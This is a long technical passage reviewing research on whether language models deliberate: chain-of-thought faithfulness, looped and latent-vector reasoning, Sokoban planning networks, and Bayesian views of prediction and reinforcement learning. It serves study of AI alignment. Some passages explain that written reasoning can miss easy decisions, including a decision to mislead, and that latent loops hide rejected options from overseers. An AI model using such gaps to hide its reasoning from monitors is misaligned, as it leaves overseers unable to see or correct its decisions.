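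Part of the explanation is that a finished chain usually states the answer, so the model only has to find it. But the early part of the chain usually doesn't contain the answer. With only the first quarter, half or three quarters of its chain, Qwen3-32B solved 13%, 33% and 60% of AIME 2024 problems. The kept text already contained the answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in a correct chain, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 22.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The model's ordinary accuracy fell across the same three benchmarks, from 86.5% on GSM8K to 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Changes to numbers led to a wrong answer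 in 64.5% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic problems, so the kind of error doesn't explain the difference. On easy problems, the model usually ignored the error and still reached the right answer.

The model sometimes corrected the mistake, which it could do only by reading the step, so these low rates don't always mean that it ignored the text. Such corrections were more common in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which followed fewer errors overall.

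Studies of activations also find large differences between tasks. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared how quickly the final answer became readable from DeepSeek-R1's activations with how quickly it appeared in the text. The gap was 0.417 on MMLU but 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, which has much harder science questions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes tell, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. When they changed the activations to push the model towards the other decision, it switched in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and its reasoning often justified the new choice. In *Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, for the first three quarters of the reasoning, a probe for the model's decision did hardly better than one that used only the input text. The decision probe scored between 0.64 and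 0.68 during that period and 0.976 at the end, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This is roughly what we should expect from the theorems. If one pass is enough to find an answer, the model can settle on it before writing a justification, but otherwise it needs the text to reach the answer. The written reasoning is therefore an unreliable record of easy decisions, including any decision to mislead someone that takes little computation. That is a problem for monitoring, but it doesn't restore the fixed-compute argument, which depended on the text being useless on hard problems.

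### What base models can already do

Most of these experiments used models that were trained further after next-token prediction. If reinforcement learning created the ability to reason in text, a defender of pure predictors could say that the loop makes little difference to models trained only on prediction.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. On 120 AIME problems, the base model was right in 10.0% of attempts and the trained model in 19.3%. They then replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. Replacing only about 4% of tokens this way raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Just making the base model begin with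 "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.2%.

The base model can evidently carry out most of the steps but doesn't reliably take them. It wrote "Wait" 0.3 times per solution, compared with 5.7 for the trained model, and its solutions were half as long. This supports dxu's view in the earlier dialogue that a small amount of reinforcement learning brings out an ability the base model largely had. The small number of borrowed tokens makes this evidence look a little stronger than it is, because each one changes everything the base model writes afterwards, and picking them requires running the trained model at every step. Favouring texts to which the base model assigned high probability brought no consistent gain on AIME.

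Whether reinforcement learning also adds new abilities is still in dispute. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models caught up with their trained versions when both had many attempts at each problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports some problems that the trained model could solve but the base model failed 256 times. Those failures don't rule out that the base model could solve them, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt would fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple skills lets a model combine them into longer solutions that the base model didn't have. Either way, base models do some useful reasoning in text before any reinforcement learning.

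### What the search is for

The fixed-compute argument applies to a system that has to answer in a single pass, such as a classifier, but not to one that can write before it answers, because the number of layers then no longer fixes the number of steps. A base model needs no further training for this, since autoregressive generation already feeds its output back in as input.

The context determines what the search aims at, and the loop does not. In the airport example, the request supplied the aim of arriving on time as cheaply as possible. The same network could look for the most comfortable journey in a context that called for it. If an accurate predictor were continuing the diary of someone who always finds an excuse to take a taxi, it would list the same three options and choose the taxi.

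## Networks that run for a variable number of steps

A chain of thought lets a transformer use its layers many times, but each round has to produce a written word. Other designs repeat layers inside the network before it writes anything. This loosens the limit on serial steps that the fixed-compute argument relied on, and the extra computation leaves no text to read.

### Repeating a block of layers

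An ordinary transformer sends a token through a stack of different layers. A looped transformer sends it through the same block of layers several times. If h₀ is the list of vectors that enters the block and hₜ is the list after t passes, then

hₜ = block(hₜ₋₁)

The weights are the same on every pass, so more passes make the network deeper without adding parameters. The number of passes can be fixed, or a halting rule can choose it separately for each token. In a common version, a small extra layer reads the token's vector after each pass and outputs a probability λₜ that the token should stop there. The probability that it is still running after t passes is

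(1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₜ)

The token stops once this falls to 10% or less, or when it reaches a maximum, say eight passes.

The word after "Paris is the capital of" is easy to predict, and the number after "The remainder when 17 × 25 is divided by 23 is" is hard to predict. The halting probabilities in the table are made up.

| Pass | Easy: λ | Easy: still running | Hard: λ | Hard: still running |
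|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 80% | 6% | 10% | 86% |
| 3 | | | 30% | 60% |
| 4 | | | 60% | 24% |
| 5 | | | 80% | 5% |

The easy token stops after two passes, and the final layers turn its vector into a high probability for "France". The hard token goes through three more passes, which may be enough for the network to multiply and then find the remainder, 11.

In 2016 Alex Graves introduced adaptive computation time, which let a recurrent network determine its own number of steps. The network adds up its halting values until they reach one, then outputs a weighted average of the states along the way. Universal Transformers (2019) applied the method to transformers, and PonderNet (2021) tried to make it more stable by using stopping probabilities like those in the table. *AdaLoop* (2026), a design for models that answer questions about audio, still uses Graves's rule,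 with at most eight passes. Its halting layer also takes the question as input, so the model can learn to use fewer passes to identify a language than to compare two pitches.

A ten-layer block that runs at most eight times is no deeper than an 80-layer transformer, so Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem about fixed depth still applies to it. The theorem would stop applying only if the number of passes grew with the length of the input. In practice, it matters more how many useful passes a network can learn to make.

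### Looped language models

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. It has two layers at the start, a block of four that repeats, and two at the end. With 32 passes, the average in training, a token goes through

2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers

Geiping and colleagues trained the model on ordinary next-token prediction, drawing the number of passes at random so that it would work at many depths. Its results on reasoning benchmarks improved with more passes, sometimes dramatically. It stopped improving early on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but kept improving with further passes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

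The block in this model also rereads the embedded text e on every pass, and its first state is random noise:

sₜ = block(e, sₜ₋₁), where s₀ is random

Jahrens and Martinetz proposed a random vector to give a model hidden choices of its own. Geiping and colleagues also use randomness, but they want the state to settle in the same place wherever it starts, so that the noise no longer affects which word the model predicts.

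Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a larger project, Ouro, in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. They trained looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. They began with eight passes, but the loss spiked, so they cut the number to four. The table shows the finished models' scores at different numbers of passes. The first column of scores is for the 1.4-billion-parameter base model on MMLU, and the second is for the larger model after fine-tuning on written reasoning.

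| Passes | Base model, MMLU | Reasoning model, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 70.3% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 64.7% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 56.3% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 39.0% |

Extra passes improve performance up to about the number used in training, then reduce it. The score of Ouro's reasoning model falls by nearly half from its best when the model runs for too many passes. A model that could deliberate for as long as a problem required would keep improving, or at least keep an answer once it had found it.

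Within the trained range, the gains are large. Zhu and colleagues report that the smaller model is comparable to an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters on most benchmarks. To find out why, they trained small networks on artificial tasks. Looping didn't help a network memorise more facts, since it stored about two bits per parameter either way. But it did help networks evaluate arithmetic expressions containing 24 operations without generating intermediate steps. A three-layer transformer solved 11.0% of these, and the same three layers run four times solved 92.2%. An ordinary transformer with twelve different layers has the same depth but solved 34.8%, so reusing the weights seems to make this kind of procedure easier to learn.

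*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a looped model meant for practical use. The Nanbeige LLM Lab at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin trained it on 28 trillion tokens, then on agent tasks with reinforcement learning. The lab reports that it outperforms the much larger Qwen3.5-9B on a range of agent benchmarks. The model always makes two passes through its layers, so its computation per token is fixed, like an ordinary transformer's, but twice as deep as its number of layers suggests. The lab found that further passes added little, slowed training and made it less stable.

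Much smaller networks use the same idea for puzzles. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) trained a network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises a draft answer and a hidden state, and it solved 45% of the abstract visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) also repeats a small shared core and trains it only on the final output, so the training doesn't specify what the intermediate states should contain. Networks like these are trained for particular kinds of problem and don't write general text.

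As of late 2026, the published looped language models are mostly small research models. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes one obstacle to using them more widely: every extra pass delays each token further, and the key-value cache normally needs separate entries for each pass. Nanbeige4.2-3B is the closest of these models to everyday use, since anyone can download it and run it as a local assistant. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) deals with bugs and memory use on Apple computers. Developers of the leading closed models mostly don't publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those models loop.

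### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

A model can also run a chain of thought without producing words. Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought) feeds the network's final-layer vector directly back in as the next input, so each step can carry far more information than a single written token.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, taught this to GPT-2 in stages. The model first learned from problems with written solutions. Later stages replaced the first written step with a vector, then the first two steps, and so on. The loss covered only the remaining text, so training pushed the model to produce vectors that made the rest of the solution easier to predict, whether or not they reproduced the deleted steps.

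Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA, a set of logic problems whose statements link concepts into a graph. The model has to find a route through the graph in up to six steps. A version of GPT-2 trained to write its reasoning often chose a wrong step early, then invented a link or arrived at the wrong concept. Coconut became more accurate as vectors replaced more of the written steps. To see what the vectors contained, Hao and colleagues interrupted the model partway and made it continue in words. They concluded that one vector can hold several possible next steps, and that the model gradually drops the bad ones, as in a breadth-first search.

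If that is right, Coconut comes closer to internal search than most of the language-model evidence so far, because it keeps several options open and ranks them. But this was a small model on an artificial task, trained on written solutions to the same kind of problem. The number of steps also didn't vary with the problem. Hao and colleagues tried using a classifier to decide when to stop, but a constant number worked about as well, so they used that. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has since reproduced the method on Llama and Qwen models with about 1 and 4 billion parameters.

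*Why Limit the Residual Stream to Layers and Not Tokens?* (2026) argues that Coconut forgets. On HotpotQA, where a question requires combining facts from several paragraphs, Coconut answered 10.4% correctly, no better than the 11.0% for written reasoning. The proposed remedy, AGCLR, adds a memory vector c that lasts from one latent step to the next. Three gates, each a list of numbers between 0 and 1, control how much the model reads (r), forgets (f) and writes (w). Leaving out some rescaling, each step computes

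h′ = (1 − f) · h + r · c

new c = c + w · h′

and feeds h′ back in as the next input. Suppose one entry of h is 2 and the same entry of c is 5, with f = 0.5, r = 0.4 and w = 0.1. Then h′ is 1 + 2 = 3, and the memory entry becomes 5.3.

With this memory, GPT-2's score on HotpotQA rose to 14.0%. Without the write gate, the score was 8.8%. When the model could write to memory only in the first two steps, it still scored 13.2%, so it seems to store most of what it needs early. On ProsQA, Coconut's score fell from 95% to 92% when the last written step was removed, while AGCLR reached 96%. Written reasoning still scored higher on GSM8K.

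These gains are small and come from single training runs. The HotpotQA test had 500 questions, so 3.6 points is 18 questions. The explanation is also doubtful. The paper measures how similar the first hidden state is to later ones, finds that the similarity falls to 0.126 by the sixth step, and calls this an 87% loss of information. But the hidden state should change as the model moves on to the next part of a problem. In Coconut's design, the earlier vectors also stay in the input, so the model can still attend to them.

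AGCLR's memory lasts only for one call. It starts at zero each time, and the weights and the input determine everything written to it afterwards, so it could be recomputed exactly from the question, like Coconut's vectors. A goal that lasted across calls would still have to be stored in the weights, the context or a file.

### Does the computation follow the difficulty?

A halting rule is meant to give hard tokens more computation. This is difficult to check in ordinary text, because nobody knows how hard each token is. In *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) therefore built a looped transformer, ANIRA, and trained it on problems whose difficulty they could set. One version chooses the number of passes for each token before the loop starts, and the other decides after every pass whether to continue.

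Both versions learned to use more passes on longer arithmetic expressions and larger graphs, although nobody had labelled any problem as hard. Early in training they used nearly all the passes available, and later they used fewer without losing accuracy. In one task the model had to list everything that a given item in a graph depends on. The version that set the number of passes in advance mostly gave extra passes to items with many outgoing links. In the version that set the number as it ran, the number depended on the state of the search, such as how deep it had gone and how many items were waiting.

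The models hadn't learned a general procedure, though. On standard algorithms such as sorting, accuracy fell sharply at input sizes missing from the training data, even sizes between two trained ones. The models still ran more passes on larger inputs, but the extra passes didn't help.

The link with difficulty also disappeared on problems written in ordinary language. Moosa and colleagues added both halting rules to a looped Llama model that could make up to eight passes, and gave it school mathematics problems with no, one or two extra clauses. As clauses were added, accuracy in the version that decided in advance fell from 45.7% to 24.1% and then 5.8%, but its average number of passes only went from 6.06 to 5.98. The other version stayed close to four passes. This may be because longer problems need more steps rather than harder ones, in which case the computation per token needn't rise.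 Moosa and colleagues conclude only that the allocation is hard to interpret in natural language.

Sometimes a halting rule barely varies the amount of computation. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and a maximum of eight passes. With one common training method, the halting layers predicted that tokens needed fewer than four passes on average, but the tokens ran for between 7.6 and 7.9. A token stops only once 90% of its stopping probability has accumulated. In one of their illustrations, a token has a predicted average of 3.7 passes, but 18% of its stopping probability is on the eighth pass, so it runs all eight.

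They traced the problem to training that scored a blend of the states from every pass rather than the state at which a token would stop. Scoring every pass and strongly penalizing late stops reduced the average to about three passes. But servers process many texts together, so a batch of 32 had to wait for its slowest token, which took 4.4 to 4.7 passes. Ouro's halting layer skipped about 10% of the passes for single tokens, but only about 1% in a batch of 32.

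*RecurTrace* (2026) reports a better result for learned halting. Its model correctly answered 1,366 of 2,400 mathematics questions from MathQA, compared with 1,313 for the best fixed number of passes at the same average depth. So a network can learn to use its steps selectively, but having a halting rule is weak evidence that a particular model does.

### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

The best evidence of planning in a recurrent network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck permanently. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a network to play it. The network has no built-in search, but it runs its layers several times before each move and carries its state over to the next move.

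Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues examined a version with 1.29 million parameters in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). It solved more levels when they gave it extra steps before its first move. It had also learned to gain time by pacing back and forth in complicated positions. Probes could predict its future moves from its hidden state, and changing the state in the directions the probes had found changed what it did next.

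Thomas Bush and colleagues decoded plans square by square in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For each square, their probes predicted which side the player would next enter from and which way a box would next leave. They could make the network follow a different route by writing that route into its hidden state. The decoded plans became more accurate during extra steps, and they emerged during training at about the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra steps. The process resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at once, and it could abandon a route that turned out to be bad.

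The Sokoban network forms routes, revises them and acts on the result, which is close to internal search and goes further than the look-ahead found in Leela's chess network. It steers towards solved levels, and its state persists from one move to the next. But its training rewarded it for getting boxes onto targets. The experiments therefore show that a small recurrent network can learn to plan towards an outcome when training rewards that outcome, but not what training on prediction alone would produce.

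### The training target of a looped predictor

Adding a loop to a language model doesn't change what its training rewards. Geiping and colleagues trained their model on the same next-token loss whether it made four passes or forty. Zhu and colleagues also used this loss to train the layer that controls when their model, Ouro, stops. In the last stage of training that layer, they measured how much each extra pass reduced the loss on the next token, and trained the layer to continue when the reduction was more than 0.005. A token therefore gets more computation when that improves the prediction enough, regardless of how the prediction affects a reader.

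Yoshua Bengio is one of Ouro's authors, and his Scientist AI proposal relies on how a predictor is trained, not on how long it may compute. That kind of argument is compatible with loops of any length. porby's argument is more vulnerable to loops because it relied partly on a network having little internal space for anything irrelevant to prediction, and a loop provides more space.

Loops also make a model harder to monitor. If Coconut rejects four routes before it writes a word, the transcript shows only the fifth route. An overseer would have to decode the rejected routes from the model's internal vectors, as Bush and colleagues did for a network about three thousand times smaller than Nanbeige4.2-3B.

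## Sampling from a posterior, and when it amounts to choosing

Sampling from a Bayesian posterior can amount to choosing when the posterior is conditioned on something having gone well. This is a problem for the view that a predictor has nothing to deliberate about, even when a loop gives it more time to deliberate, because its outputs are samples from a posterior and not choices. Language models roughly fit this description of a predictor.

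### Predicting text by guessing its source

If GPT-3 reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", its most probable next word is "Polish", although nobody trained it to learn from examples. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suggest that the model works out what kind of document it is reading. They assume that every document has a hidden concept θ, such as the format of an encyclopaedia biography, which determines how one word leads to the next. The model starts with a prior over concepts, updates it on the prompt and averages the predictions of the concepts that remain:

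p(next word | prompt) = sum over θ of p(next word | θ, prompt) · p(θ | prompt)

Suppose that 10% of the documents containing "Marie Curie was" are lists of nationalities and the rest are biographies. The next word is a nationality 95% of the time in the lists and 20% of the time in the biographies. Without any examples, the predictor should give a nationality a probability of 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 27.5%. If each example is ten times as likely to appear in a list as in a biography, two examples raise the odds of a list from 1:9 to 100:9. The probability of a nationality is then 89%, and the sampling program draws a word from the updated distribution.

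Xie and colleagues proved that if there are enough examples and the right concept differs enough from the others, the posterior concentrates on that concept. The proof covers documents generated by hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes, and a predictor that has learned their distribution perfectly. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes a Bayesian account for large models in practical settings.

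### Do language models update this way?

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests models on data whose order doesn't matter. Suppose a model is given the results of 50 tosses of a biased coin. A Bayesian would give toss 51 and toss 75 the same chance of heads. If the model generates the tosses in between, they add no information about the coin, so its forecast for toss 75, averaged over many generated sequences, should stay the same. This is called the martingale property.

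Most models passed when they made up 25 coin tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception. The models failed more often with 100. Every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on invented patient records. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from examples in the context is not Bayesian. They suggested that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coin tosses.

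A predictor can fail such a test and still be nearly right. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that the order of examples affects transformers when it shouldn't, but they measure how much this worsens the predictions. After 256 random symbols of two kinds, the expected loss of Qwen2.5-14B was only 0.011 bits per symbol higher than an exact Bayesian predictor's, and its probabilities were off by about three percentage points on average. With four kinds of symbol, the extra loss was 0.022 bits. These figures include a small correction that keeps every probability above zero. The model's predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies, which put a symbol's probability at zero until it has appeared. Chlon and colleagues don't claim that transformers are literally posterior samplers.

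Models can also calculate a posterior in writing, which is a different ability. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented classes of protein, told models how each class behaves in experiments and asked for the probability of each class as results came in. Models that answered directly were far off, but recent models that could reason first were almost exact when the problem had a simple formula. On problems that needed a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it hadn't run, until the researchers gave it a programming tool.

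Filbry and colleagues also asked for probabilities of related events, such as an event and its opposite. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers contradicted each other in more than half the cases for almost every model and type of question. Within one conversation, Gemma 4 31B gave contradictory answers in only one case out of 30. A model can therefore apply Bayes' rule well in one context without all its answers coming from a single set of beliefs.

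Together, these results support a loose version of the Bayesian view. They measure how large the errors are, but not whether the errors favour some outcome in the world, so they don't rule out that the errors reflect a preference.

### The argument that sampling isn't choosing

The purest case of sampling from a posterior is the network Yoshua Bengio proposes in his essay *AI Scientists*. It reads data and samples theories, and simple theories that explain the data well come up most often. Bengio says of this system, "It has no goal and it does not plan."

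The strongest version of the argument is that a chooser ranks its outputs by their effects, so changing the effects changes the output. A sampler's probabilities depend only on the prior and the evidence, not on the effects of its answers. A good forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain whether or not rain would ruin a wedding. A sampler also produces bad options as often as the evidence warrants. For example, a predictor reproduces a weak chess player's blunders, which someone trying to win wouldn't do on purpose.

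*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a flight recommendation task that shows the difference between having a posterior and making a choice. An assistant watches which flights a user picks, infers how much the user cares about things like price and duration, and recommends one of three new flights. The posterior covers only the user's preferences, so to make a recommendation the assistant also has to work out how much the user would like each flight, on average over the posterior, and pick the best.

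The original Gemma 2 9B matched an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations only slightly more often than chance. Fine-tuning on those recommendations raised the match rate to 84%, compared with 69% for fine-tuning on the users' true choices. Probes found information about the user's preferences inside both fine-tuned models, but the one trained on true choices made less use of it. So a network can have beliefs that it doesn't fully act on, and a defender of samplers can hope to build one that has beliefs without choosing.

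### Conditioning on success

The argument fails when the evidence includes the outcome. Suppose that of 1,000 letters asking a shop for a refund, 200 cite consumer law and 800 are merely polite. Citing the law works 90% of the time, and politeness alone works 10%. A predictor that continues an ordinary letter should cite the law 20% of the time.

Now put a heading above the letter that says the writer got the refund. Of the 1,000 letters, 180 legal ones and 80 polite ones succeed, so the probability of citing the law is 180/260, or 69%. In general,

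p(action | success) ∝ p(action) · p(success | action)

The right-hand side includes the action's effects, which were supposed to have no influence. Suppose instead that, according to the heading, the writer sent the same letter to several shops and all of them paid. If the shops decide independently, each refund multiplies by nine the odds that the writer sent the legal letter.

| Refunds in the heading | Probability of citing the law | Chance that another shop would pay |
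|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 26% |
| 1 | 69% | 65% |
| 2 | 95% | 86% |
| 3 | 99% | 90% |

Always citing the law would succeed 90% of the time, so with three refunds the sampler does almost as well as a system that picks the best letter every time. This is outcome-steering, because the sampler also adapts to which letter is more likely to succeed. If the context indicates that this kind of shop ignores legal threats but usually gives in to politeness, the two success rates swap, and with one refund in the heading the probability of a polite letter is 97%.

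Lowering the sampling temperature favours whatever is already most probable, whereas a stricter condition favours whatever works. At a temperature of 0.5, an ordinary letter would cite the law only 6% of the time.

The prior still restrains the sampler, but a maximiser has no such restraint. A third kind of letter, which threatens the shopkeeper's family, might make up only one in a million letters but work 99% of the time. A system whose only goal was the refund would write the threat at once. The conditioned sampler is more likely to cite the law than to threaten until the heading reports 129 refunds in a row, because each refund raises the odds of a threat relative to a legal letter by only 10%.

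By then a good predictor would treat the heading as possibly false. If one heading in ten is a boast added to an ordinary letter, the 69% in the table falls to 64%, and a heading that claims 129 refunds is more likely to be a boast than a heading that claims one. A program that tests the letters and discards those that fail avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the heading. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this kind of filtering as a way to sample from a posterior without changing the model's weights.

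### Reinforcement learning and the same formula

Reinforcement learning seems like the opposite of sampling, since it trains a model to get a reward. But developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Korbak and colleagues analyse the usual objective, in which π₀(x) is the probability that the original model writes the text x, π(x) is the probability after training, and r(x) is the reward:

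average of r(x) under π − β · KL(π, π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible policy is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r(x) and put the result into the objective, which becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so that is where the objective is highest.

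This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence. In the refund example, let the reward be the logarithm of the letter's chance of success. With β = 1, the best policy cites the law 69% of the time. With β = 1/3, the chance of success is cubed and the figure rises to 99%, the same as if the heading had reported three refunds. Without a penalty, the best policy produces only the texts with the highest reward, while a very large penalty keeps it close to the original model.

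Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) is the standard reference for treating control as inference in this way. The equivalence holds for the best policy, which real training only approximates. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping training early.

Sampling can even replace the training. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) run a language model on a task many times in parallel. A separate network, trained on earlier runs, estimates how much reward each run will earn. Partway through, the program drops unpromising runs and copies promising ones, so that the survivors approximate samples from π*. On SciWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.25 in a single run and 0.67 with this method, although picking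 the best of 15 ordinary runs gave 0.62. With 25 runs, a small Qwen model outscored a copy of itself trained with reinforcement learning. On a crafting game, however, GPT-5.1 did worse with the method, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.89 for the best of 15 ordinary runs.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models, and that it is better to think of fine-tuning as updating a distribution. Describing it this way doesn't change which letters the model writes, so it doesn't show that a fine-tuned model merely samples.

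Any distribution π that gives some probability to every text is the best policy for some reward, namely β times the logarithm of π(x)/π₀(x). For example, a model that gives "mat" a 70% chance after "The cat sat on the" can be described as earning a reward for doing so. Since this holds for every such predictor, the equivalence isn't evidence that any particular one is an agent either. The formula can't distinguish sampling from soft choice, which favours better options without always taking the best.

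Randomness doesn't distinguish sampling from choosing either. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020), which finds a shortcoming in Levine's framing, begins with Thompson sampling, a method that draws one hypothesis from the posterior and takes whichever action would be best if that hypothesis were true. The actions are random because they depend on a sample, but the method still chooses each one.

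### Who supplies the condition

The best reply is that a user, not the sampler, put the refund into the heading, and without the heading the same predictor goes back to citing the law 20% of the time. porby's *FAQ* makes this argument, but accepts that a strong predictor would bring about a disaster if somebody conditioned it to predict only disastrous sequences. It also argues that asking a predictor for stronger chess doesn't produce something that cares only about chess, because the rest of what it learned from its training data still applies. The million-to-one threat shows how that could work, and how a strict enough condition could undo it.

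Bengio makes a similar concession about another network in his proposal, which answers questions by averaging over the sampled theories. He says that this network can serve as an agent if the question contains a goal. The goal then comes from whoever asks the question.

This reply works when the user states the condition. It works less well for fine-tuned models, where the developer chose the reward and training built it into the weights, so a user who asks for nothing in particular may still get text that scores well. Such a model approximates a posterior, so "it only samples from a posterior" is as true of it as of a base model. To exclude goals, a defender has to say what the posterior is conditioned on. It may be conditioned on evidence about what is true but not on the assumption that a desired result occurs, a distinction that is not part of Bayes' rule.

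### Prompts that only imply success

A prompt can imply success without mentioning it. If a letter appears under the title "Model letters for consumers", a reader can infer that such letters tend to work, and so can a good predictor. The same goes for code from a popular software library or a proof in a textbook. The *FAQ* notes that even a few lines of everyday dialogue carry an enormous number of implicit conditions, which a strong predictor has to detect. Users may therefore supply an aim without noticing. A prompt can also suggest an author who has aims, which raises a further problem about what the predictor infers.

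Even a prompt with no hint of success may not be neutral, because people select what they publish. Suppose people post half of the refund letters that worked and 5% of those that didn't. Of the 1,000 letters, 91 legal ones and 76 polite ones end up online. A predictor trained on them would begin with "Dear Sir or Madam" and cite the law 54% of the time, although only 20% of the original writers did. The rate is higher because of what people chose to post, even though neither the user nor the developer asked for a refund.

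The preferences of the people who wrote and selected the text affect the probabilities that an accurate predictor reproduces, so preferences do influence its output. But they don't add up to one aim that the predictor pursues everywhere. People post refund letters that worked, and they also publish tragedies in which every plan fails. The same predictor would write a letter that gets the refund when continuing a post of the first kind, and a letter that ruins its sender when continuing a tragedy.

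## Goal-directed authors inside a predictor's hypotheses

People who write refund letters want refunds, and a predictor that infers what the writer wants can better predict the rest of the letter. An accurate posterior over text therefore includes models of people with aims. This complicates the claim that a predictor has no goals, because one of those models can come to determine everything the predictor writes.

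### Inferring the author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, breaks the writing of a text into steps. A person has beliefs B and desires D, which lead to an intention I, which leads to an utterance U. A language model in training sees only the utterances, so it learns an approximation of

p(U) = sum over B, D and I of p(B, D) · p(I | B, D) · p(U | I)

The beliefs and desires never appear in the data, but representing them helps with prediction.

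Andreas tested this on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believes a set of statements A, another believes a set B, and the third believes everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has one author and contains ten statements. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles without author labels. Of the articles the network generated, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. A probe of the network's state at the fifth token identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type, it wrote that type's statements 89% of the time.

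The network as a whole has no coherent beliefs, since one article can contradict the next. Within an article, though, it usually keeps to one author's views. Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment in which a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews developed a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. The unit matched reviewers' ratings with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

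### An aim that persists by inference

Suppose 1% of the posts on a mattress forum come from people paid to promote a certain brand, so the odds that a post comes from a promoter start at 1 to 99. One post begins with several sentences, each of which a promoter is twice as likely to write as an ordinary customer is. Each sentence therefore doubles the odds. A promoter recommends the brand in the next sentence 60% of the time, and an ordinary customer does so 2% of the time.

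| Sentences read | Odds of a promoter | Probability of a promoter | Chance that the next sentence recommends the brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 3% |
| 3 | 8 to 99 | 7% | 6% |
| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24% | 16% |
| 7 | 128 to 99 | 56% | 35% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% | 55% |

A transformer doesn't need to store the aim, because it processes the ten sentences again each time and arrives at the same 91%. If the next sentence recommends the brand, the probability rises to 99.7%, and it would then take more contrary evidence to make the aim unlikely.

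If another user complains about the price, a promoter will probably offer a discount code, and if the complaint is that the mattress is too soft, a promoter will suggest the firmer model. An accurate predictor writes the fitting reply in each case, so its output changes with circumstances in ways that help to sell the mattress. Deleting the ten sentences returns the probability of a promoter to 1%.

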